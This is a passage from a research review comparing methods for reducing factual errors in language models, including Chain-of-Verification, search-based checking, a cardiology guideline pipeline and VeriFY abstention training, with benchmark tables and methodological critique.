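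The guarantee is an average over many questions, and it can fail if users ask about more obscure people than those in the labelled set. The method solves the problem of setting the cut-off, but it still needs scores from the model that separate true claims from false ones. Without them, it will still meet its target, but by deleting nearly everything, since an empty answer contains no false claims.

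Deletion can also leave a claim without the statement it depends on. To avoid this, *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) maps which claims follow from which and keeps only sets that still make sense together. But according to *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), that method assumes access to the true dependencies between claims, which may not be available in practice.

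### Comparisons at equal cost

Kamoi and colleagues recommend that any claim that self-correction is superior include a comparison with strong alternatives that use a similar amount of computation. They found that many self-correction papers made no such comparison. Huang and colleagues show why it matters. They tested debate, a method in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read each other's answers and revise their own. With nine responses, debate solved 83.0% of the school mathematics problems, while a majority vote over nine independent answers solved 88.2%. A majority vote over only three answers solved 82.5%.

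*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* has the closest comparison of this kind for Chain-of-Verification. It includes the factored variant with two to four questions, which takes five to seven calls, and majority voting over ten samples. The scores are averages across the eight models.

| Test | Plain answer | Chain-of-Verification | Majority of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMC, competition mathematics | 39.1% | 45.0% | 54.1% |
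| AIME, harder competition mathematics | 18.4% | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| MATH, hardest level | 33.1% | 35.4% | 39.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 33.6% | 34.3% | 36.0% |
| Commonsense | 78.6% | 75.6% | 85.0% |

Voting had a higher average than Chain-of-Verification on all five tests that compared them, but used somewhat more compute. For the two GPT-OSS models, however, Chain-of-Verification beat voting on every test except commonsense. Some of their gain may have come from a second chance to finish, because solutions were limited to 2,048 tokens, which is short for models that think at length. Most of these tests measure reasoning, and all have short final answers that a program can count, which suits voting. On a sixth test, of arithmetic word problems, Chain-of-Verification lowered the average from 70.9% to 62.9%, but the paper gives no voting score.

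For images, however, Zhu and colleagues report that Chain-of-Verification beat majority voting by 1.5 to 2.2 points on average for each of three models. They used the same decoding budget for all methods unless they specified otherwise, but they don't report how many calls or tokens these two methods used.

On factual text, Wang and colleagues didn't give each method the same amount of computation. With ten drafts of 20 facts each, self-endorsement needs 1,800 calls just to compare facts with drafts, while Chain-of-Verification, as they describe it, needs about 23 calls in total. But they also tried self-endorsement with only two drafts, which takes 45 calls: two to write the drafts, two to extract the facts, 40 for the comparisons and one for the rewrite. It still scored 70.4% with the 70B model, compared with 64.0% for Chain-of-Verification.

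Those 45 calls are close to the 43 that factor+revise would need for the same draft, but Wang and colleagues apparently ran the factored variant, which needs fewer calls. Their result favours sampling, though an explicit cross-check might still close the gap. A direct test would give both methods the same number of tokens on a current model and count the supported and unsupported facts that remain.

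## What changes when the check uses outside evidence or is trained into the model?

Documents can supply facts that a model's weights lack, which more drafts or verification questions cannot do. In the most direct comparison, a self-check improved answers much more with a search engine than from memory alone. But documents also introduce new kinds of error, and a rewrite can still spoil correct claims. Training a model to check itself also removes many wrong answers, mostly because the model learns to abstain.

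### The same check with and without search

In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) tested the same checking procedure with and without Google. The model first answered a question using chain-of-thought prompting. It then wrote search queries about its answer, received up to 400 characters from the top web page for each query, criticised the answer and wrote a new one. It could do this up to three times. Without Google, the prompts stayed the same, but the model wrote the evidence itself.

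The experiments tested ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, on 500 questions from each of three datasets. The scores are F1, which here measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct answer.

| Model | Questions | First answer | Check from memory | Check with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | AmbigNQ | 64.3 | 67.3 | 74.9 |
| ChatGPT | TriviaQA | 79.2 | 79.9 | 81.7 |
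| ChatGPT | HotpotQA | 42.8 | 46.1 | 52.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | AmbigNQ | 58.6 | 58.3 | 64.9 |
| text-davinci-003 | TriviaQA | 74.5 | 74.7 | 80.6 |
| text-davinci-003 | HotpotQA | 46.1 | 46.1 | 50.5 |

On average, checking from memory added 2.3 points for ChatGPT and nothing for text-davinci-003, while checking with search added 7.7 points for ChatGPT and 5.6 for text-davinci-003. The comparison may slightly understate how well checking from memory can work, because the model could see its first answer while it wrote the evidence. Factored checking would have hidden that answer. On TriviaQA, though, a majority vote over ten of ChatGPT's closed-book answers scored 81.3, almost the same as the check with search.

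Even with search, the check made some right answers wrong. Gou and colleagues also ran a version that used the answer key to leave right answers alone, so the gap between the two versions shows how many right answers the ordinary check lost. On AmbigNQ, ChatGPT's first answer exactly matched an accepted answer for 259 of the 500 questions. The check corrected 89 wrong answers and turned 38 right ones wrong. Some of those 38 may only be rewordings, which exact-match scoring can count as wrong.

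The order of the steps also mattered. ChatGPT scored 69.8 on TriviaQA when it searched before answering, compared with 79.2 when it answered from memory. Drafting from memory and then searching did better than searching first, by an average of 8.2 points across the three sets. A short snippet from one page is a poor basis for an answer, and a model that drafts first can keep what it already knows. Better search tools may have narrowed this gap since 2023.

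### Checking summaries against their sources

George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, built a check for summaries of academic papers. They work at Elicit, which makes a research tool, and they describe Chain-of-Verification as effectively the same method. The main difference is that their checker has the source text.

Each summary answered a question using the abstracts of eight papers, with citations. The checker compared each sentence separately with the abstracts it cited. The model then revised the summary using the criticisms of any unsupported sentences. By the checker's count, unsupported claims fell from 1.26 to 0.69 per summary for GPT-4 and from 2.32 to 1.43 for Claude 2.

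The same method produced the criticisms and the final count, so the improvement partly measures how well the revision satisfied the checker. George and Stuhlmüller inspected about a hundred of GPT-4's verdicts by hand. They agreed with all of the "supported" verdicts but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. They therefore multiplied all the counts by two-thirds, which assumes that false alarms are equally common before and after revision.

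In another test, GPT-4 was asked to find and fix its own false claims without splitting the summary up. This raised the number of false claims from 1.55 to 2.13. An increase is consistent with other results on open-ended review, but its size is doubtful because the paper elsewhere gives GPT-4's starting count as 1.26.

Their better evidence for factoring comes from HaluEval, a benchmark in which half the summaries contain a planted error. ChatGPT classified 63.3% of the summaries correctly when it checked all the claims in one prompt and 71.2% when it checked each claim in a separate prompt. So separate prompts can help even when the model is given the evidence.

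Many of the errors were subtle. One summary reported that British family doctors who held their own budgets had secured shorter waiting times for their patients. The cited abstract said only that the study investigated whether they had. A check from memory could easily pass this claim, which is plausible and may be true. Only a check against the abstract can show that the source doesn't support it.

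### Five stages for cardiology questions

The cardiology pipeline that Masimov and colleagues built keeps the draft, the list of claims and the rewrite, but checks the claims against guidelines from the European Society of Cardiology:

1. GPT-5.4 answers a medical question from memory in six or seven sentences, with instructions to be specific and not to hedge.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, a cheaper model, splits the answer into claims and separates general medical statements from statements about the patient.
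3. A search program finds the five guideline passages closest in meaning to each general statement.
4. GPT-4.1-mini labels the claim supported, refuted or unverifiable, using only those passages, and gives a reason.
5. GPT-5.4 rewrites the refuted claims, and the new answer goes back through the check, for up to three rounds.

The 160 questions cover four guidelines, and 100 of the questions describe a patient. A practising internist approved all 160. Masimov and colleagues ran each question three times through each of four versions of the search, which gave 1,920 final answers for less than two cents each.

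The first check refuted 606 claims across all these runs, of which 284 actually contradicted the guidelines. In the final answers, the checker still refuted 76 claims, of which 49 were real errors. These errors appeared in 32 answers, or 1.7% of the total.

The paper's figure of a tenfold reduction in hallucinated content comes from comparing 284 *claims* at the start with 32 *answers* at the end. Measured in claims both times, the reduction is from 284 to 49, a little less than sixfold.

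Neither figure includes errors that the checker accepted. To estimate these, the internist reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the verdicts and found five wrong. The sample overrepresented claims that a second model had disputed. Adjusting for that gives an estimated error rate of 3.2%, or about 452 of the 14,274 accepted claims. Adding those 452 errors to both totals gives 736 errors before correction and 501 after, so the pipeline removed only about a third. Because the estimate rests on few claims, its 95% confidence interval is wide, allowing a reduction of anywhere from 19% to 62%.

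The same figures give a detection rate of about 39% and a false alarm rate of about 2%. More than half the flags were still mistaken, because only about one claim in twenty was wrong. So even when the check has the right document, most of its flags can be mistaken if the draft is already accurate.

### What the rewrite did with each flag

Many of the 606 flags concern the same claim in different runs. Grouping them leaves 160 distinct claims, including 59 real errors and 75 correct claims that the checker misjudged.

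| After the rewrite | Real errors | Correct claims wrongly refuted |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 38 | 18 |
| Weakened to something easier to defend | 8 | 17 |
| Wrong because of the rewrite | 4 | 15 |
| Unchanged | 1 | 12 |
| Still refuted after the last round | 6 | 8 |
| Different results in different runs | 2 | 5 |

The rewrite fixed nearly two-thirds of the real errors, a much higher rate than the closed-book repair rates described earlier. GPT-5.4 received the checker's reason for each refutation, so it usually had some indication of the right answer. But when the reason was wrong, the rewrite tended to follow it. A fifth of the correct claims in the table became errors, and the corrections introduced 17 of the 49 real errors left in the final answers.

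In 85% to 95% of runs, depending on the search version, the checker found no refuted claims at the end. A claim can pass this check because the rewrite corrected it, or because the rewrite made it too vague for any passage to contradict.

### How documents mislead a checker

Errors can occur when the search retrieves a passage that matches the words of a claim but concerns a different situation. Many thresholds in medical guidelines apply only to certain patients, so the closest passage may cover the right measurement but a different group of patients. Masimov and colleagues got their best results by searching only the guideline section that the question came from, which found 47 of the 59 real errors over three runs, compared with 42 when the search covered everything. Restricting the search to the right guideline, but not the section, made almost no difference. This method therefore depends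 on identifying the right section first, which a doctor might be able to do but a general chatbot usually can't.

The checker can also misread a relevant passage. It refuted 235 claims that agreed with the guidelines. Given the same passages and instructions, GPT-5.4 refuted 113 of them too, so a stronger checker would probably avoid about half of these mistakes. Among the accepted claims that the internist reviewed, 3 of the 11 that GPT-5.4 disputed were wrong, compared with 2 of the other 89. It would therefore make sense to have an expert review the claims on which the two models disagree.

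Catching some of the errors doesn't require a better language model. Two answers gave a threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline has 170, and the checker accepted both. A simple program that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the passage would catch this. The researchers think that comparing numbers and the strength of recommendations would have caught four of the five errors the internist found.

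For other claims, the collection has no document that could settle them. Another 50 flags were for statements that were correct according to a source outside the collection, and 37 were for statements from a different version of a guideline. When no passage is relevant to a claim, the cardiology pipeline labels the claim unverifiable and leaves it in the answer. George and Stuhlmüller count such a claim as a hallucination even if it is true.

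The strict rule suits a summary, whose purpose is to report its sources. For an ordinary question, it would delete many true claims, while the lenient rule lets unchecked errors through. Telling the reader which claims had no evidence would avoid both problems but make the answer less tidy.

Search can make good answers worse too. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, asked models to describe 500 people, organisations and other subjects taken from real chat logs, with and without a search tool. Answers were grouped into low, middle and high accuracy. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, gave 150 highly accurate answers from memory, and 48 of those (32%) fell to a lower group when it had to search. Of its 350 less accurate answers, 154 (44%) rose to a higher group with search. The tool returned only titles, snippets and web addresses, so whole pages might have done less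 harm.

### Training a model to test its own answer

Searching takes time at every question, and so does a chain of prompts. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, instead trained models to do the checking as part of answering. Their method, VeriFY, covers short factual questions and ends in an answer or an abstention. They built the training examples from TriviaQA in these steps:

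1. The model answers a question.
2. A larger model, Gemma-3-27B, writes a probing question about the same fact.
3. The first model answers the probing question without seeing its earlier answer.
4. It answers the original question again, this time with the probing question and its answer in the prompt.
5. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree.
6. If they agree, the example ends with the answer. If they don't, it ends with a statement that the model doesn't know.

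In one of the paper's examples, the model is asked who was president when the first *Peanuts* cartoon appeared, and it answers Dwight Eisenhower. Asked which US leader held office in the year the strip first appeared, it answers Harry Truman, and it gives Truman again when it returns to the original question. Because the answers conflict, the example ends in an abstention.

Truman is correct. Chain-of-Verification would probably have replaced Eisenhower with Truman, but this example trains the model to withhold the correct answer it had already found. The reason for this caution is that a conflict shows that at least one answer is wrong but not which one, and a wrong correction does more harm than an abstention.

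If the model has named Toronto as the capital of Canada, a probing question might rephrase the original, reverse it ("Toronto is the capital of which country?") or ask when and why Toronto became the capital. Of nine forms of question tested one at a time, rephrasing struck the best balance between avoiding errors and keeping right answers. A mixture of four forms did better than any single one, and adding more didn't help.

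Altinisik and colleagues trained the model to write all the stages of each example as one continuous text. The trained model writes the probing question and the verdict itself, so it needs no helper. But it also writes its probing answer directly below its first answer, so it loses the protection of factored checking. The training may partly compensate for this, since the examples contain many probing answers that contradict the first answer.

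The choice of training examples also leaves a gap. The researchers kept an example only if the first answer was right and the second agreed with it, or the first was wrong and the second disagreed. This excluded cases where the model gave the same wrong answer twice, which a check based on agreement can't detect. Training on the remaining examples therefore does nothing to fix the main weakness of asking again.

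### Why the training skips false answers

Fine-tuning normally makes every word of an example more likely, so without some precaution, the *Peanuts* example would train the model to answer "Eisenhower" and then doubt that answer.

VeriFY avoids this by leaving false stages out of the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. In what the paper calls minimal masking,

loss = − Σ log *P*(word | all the text before it),

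where the sum covers only the words in stages that contain no false answer. "Eisenhower" adds nothing to the sum, so training doesn't push the model to produce it. The name still appears in the text before the later stages, which lets the model learn how to continue after a wrong first answer. A stricter version, span masking, leaves out everything up to the end of the last false stage.

The results support masking, and its clearest benefit is preventing excessive caution. Minimal masking produced more right answers than unmasked training in all eight models tested, because the models abstained less. The results give less support to the stated reason for masking, which is that unmasked training teaches models false facts. If it did, it should have produced more wrong answers than minimal masking, but it produced fewer in five of the eight models.

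### VeriFY against refusal training and sampling

The VeriFY paper's abstract reports that the method cut hallucination rates by 9.7% to 53.3% and recall by 0.4% to 5.7%, but these ranges don't match the paper's TriviaQA table. With minimal masking, wrong answers on TriviaQA fell by 32% to 70%, depending on the model, and recall fell by 6% to 14%. The paper measures recall by how many previously answerable questions a model still answers. On that test, the method therefore appears to reduce wrong answers more than the abstract suggests, but also to lose more recall.

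The table below gives the results for Gemma-2-9B as percentages of all TriviaQA questions. The last column is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is how Jackson and colleagues score answers.

| Method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.0 | 22.0 | 0.9 | 55.0 |
| Refusal training | 64.3 | 6.9 | 28.8 | 57.4 |
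| Self-consistency | 74.0 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 62.7 |
| VeriFY, no masking | 70.5 | 6.6 | 22.9 | 63.9 |
| VeriFY, minimal masking | 74.3 | 9.7 | 16.0 | 64.6 |

Refusal training replaces each wrong answer in the training data with "I don't know". It removed about as many errors as unmasked VeriFY, but the model's rate of right answers fell by nearly 13 points. With minimal masking, VeriFY lowered that rate by only 2.7 points and still removed more than half the errors.

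Self-consistency, which here means sampling extra answers and abstaining unless at least half of them agree with the first, came much closer to VeriFY. For Gemma-2-9B, it was only 1.6 points worse on wrong answers and 0.3 points worse on right ones. It required no training, but it needs several samples for every question, whereas VeriFY needs one longer answer.

The difference is larger for smaller models. With self-consistency, Qwen2.5-3B's right answers dropped from 55.5% to 14.8%, while VeriFY kept 50.0%. For self-consistency, the model also had to judge whether its samples agreed, and it apparently did so badly. Altinisik and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable judge might be necessary, so the result doesn't clearly show that VeriFY is better than sampling.

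The paper doesn't compare its trained model with an untrained model given the six steps as a chain of prompts, which is the comparison that matters most for self-verification prompting. Its test without training instead inserts an unrelated question and answer before the model tries again. The results therefore show that a trained check works, but not how much better it is than a prompted one.

VeriFY also helped on other questions. On HotpotQA, it raised the share of Gemma-2-9B's attempted answers that were right from 44.2% to 56.0%, although self-consistency reached 55.9%. The training examples didn't transfer between model families. When Gemma-2-9B trained on examples made by Qwen2.5-7B, it declined only about 1.5% of the TriviaQA questions, probably because examples of another model's mistakes don't show a model which facts it lacks.

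### Rewards from a model's internal signals

Prasad and colleagues trained a model to repair long answers rather than to abstain from short ones. When their probes mark a claim as probably false, the model keeps, retracts or corrects it. Other probes score the result, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring repairs more likely. Gemini 2.5 Pro labelled the probes' training data with access to web search, so the training used outside evidence, but the model doesn't need it afterwards.

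With the full system running, Gemma 3 12B produced 58% fewer hallucinations. The trained model alone accounted for 10 percentage points of that reduction. Repairing flagged claims added 13 points, and inserting the repairs while the model was still writing added another 35, because it made the rest of the text more accurate. For each flagged claim, the system generated 32 possible repairs and used the probes to choose among them. Most of the benefit therefore depends on a monitoring system that keeps running after training.

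The 10-point gain is still notable because the trained model made about as many claims per answer as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it didn't improve simply by writing less. Inserting repairs shortened the answers slightly, to 59.1 claims.

The full system also left many errors uncorrected. The probes caught 56% of the hallucinations, and the model failed to fix or properly retract 42% of those. But using the probes to pick the best of 256 repairs gave a success rate nearly 15 percentage points higher than asking the model to score the repairs from 1 to 10. Prompting can use only what the model writes, so it misses some of the information that the probes can detect.

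### Factual errors in the models of 2026

AI labs now routinely test closed-book recall and abstention. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, the model answered 70.2% of questions correctly without search on SimpleQA Verified, a Google set of short factual questions. The rest includes both abstentions and errors.

Better recall hasn't always made models better at deciding when to answer. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first for accuracy on AA-Omniscience but 15th for avoiding wrong answers when it lacked the right one. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinated markedly less than the previous Sonnet.

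In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstained less often on closed-book questions than Mythos 5 had. It gave more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the margin of error. VeriFY has the opposite effect, leading models to give fewer right and fewer wrong answers. Current models evidently still give wrong answers that a good check could turn into abstentions, but the check would not improve the net score if it also suppressed the extra right answers.

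These scores don't measure the effect of adding a verification prompt, because they already include any checking that a model does while thinking. Thinking alone recovers many facts that a model can't recall directly, so a prompt could only reduce the errors that remain after thinking.

The results on search suggest that there may be little room for improvement. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 for factual accuracy without search and 0.86 when it searched every time, while GPT-OSS-120B rose from 0.61 to 0.76. When GPT-5.5 could choose, it searched for 32% of the subjects and again scored 0.85. Picking the better of its answers with and without search for each subject would have scored 0.94, so search helped with some subjects and hurt with others. But part of that gain is luck, because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, and the better of two attempts will score higher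 on average even if search makes no difference.
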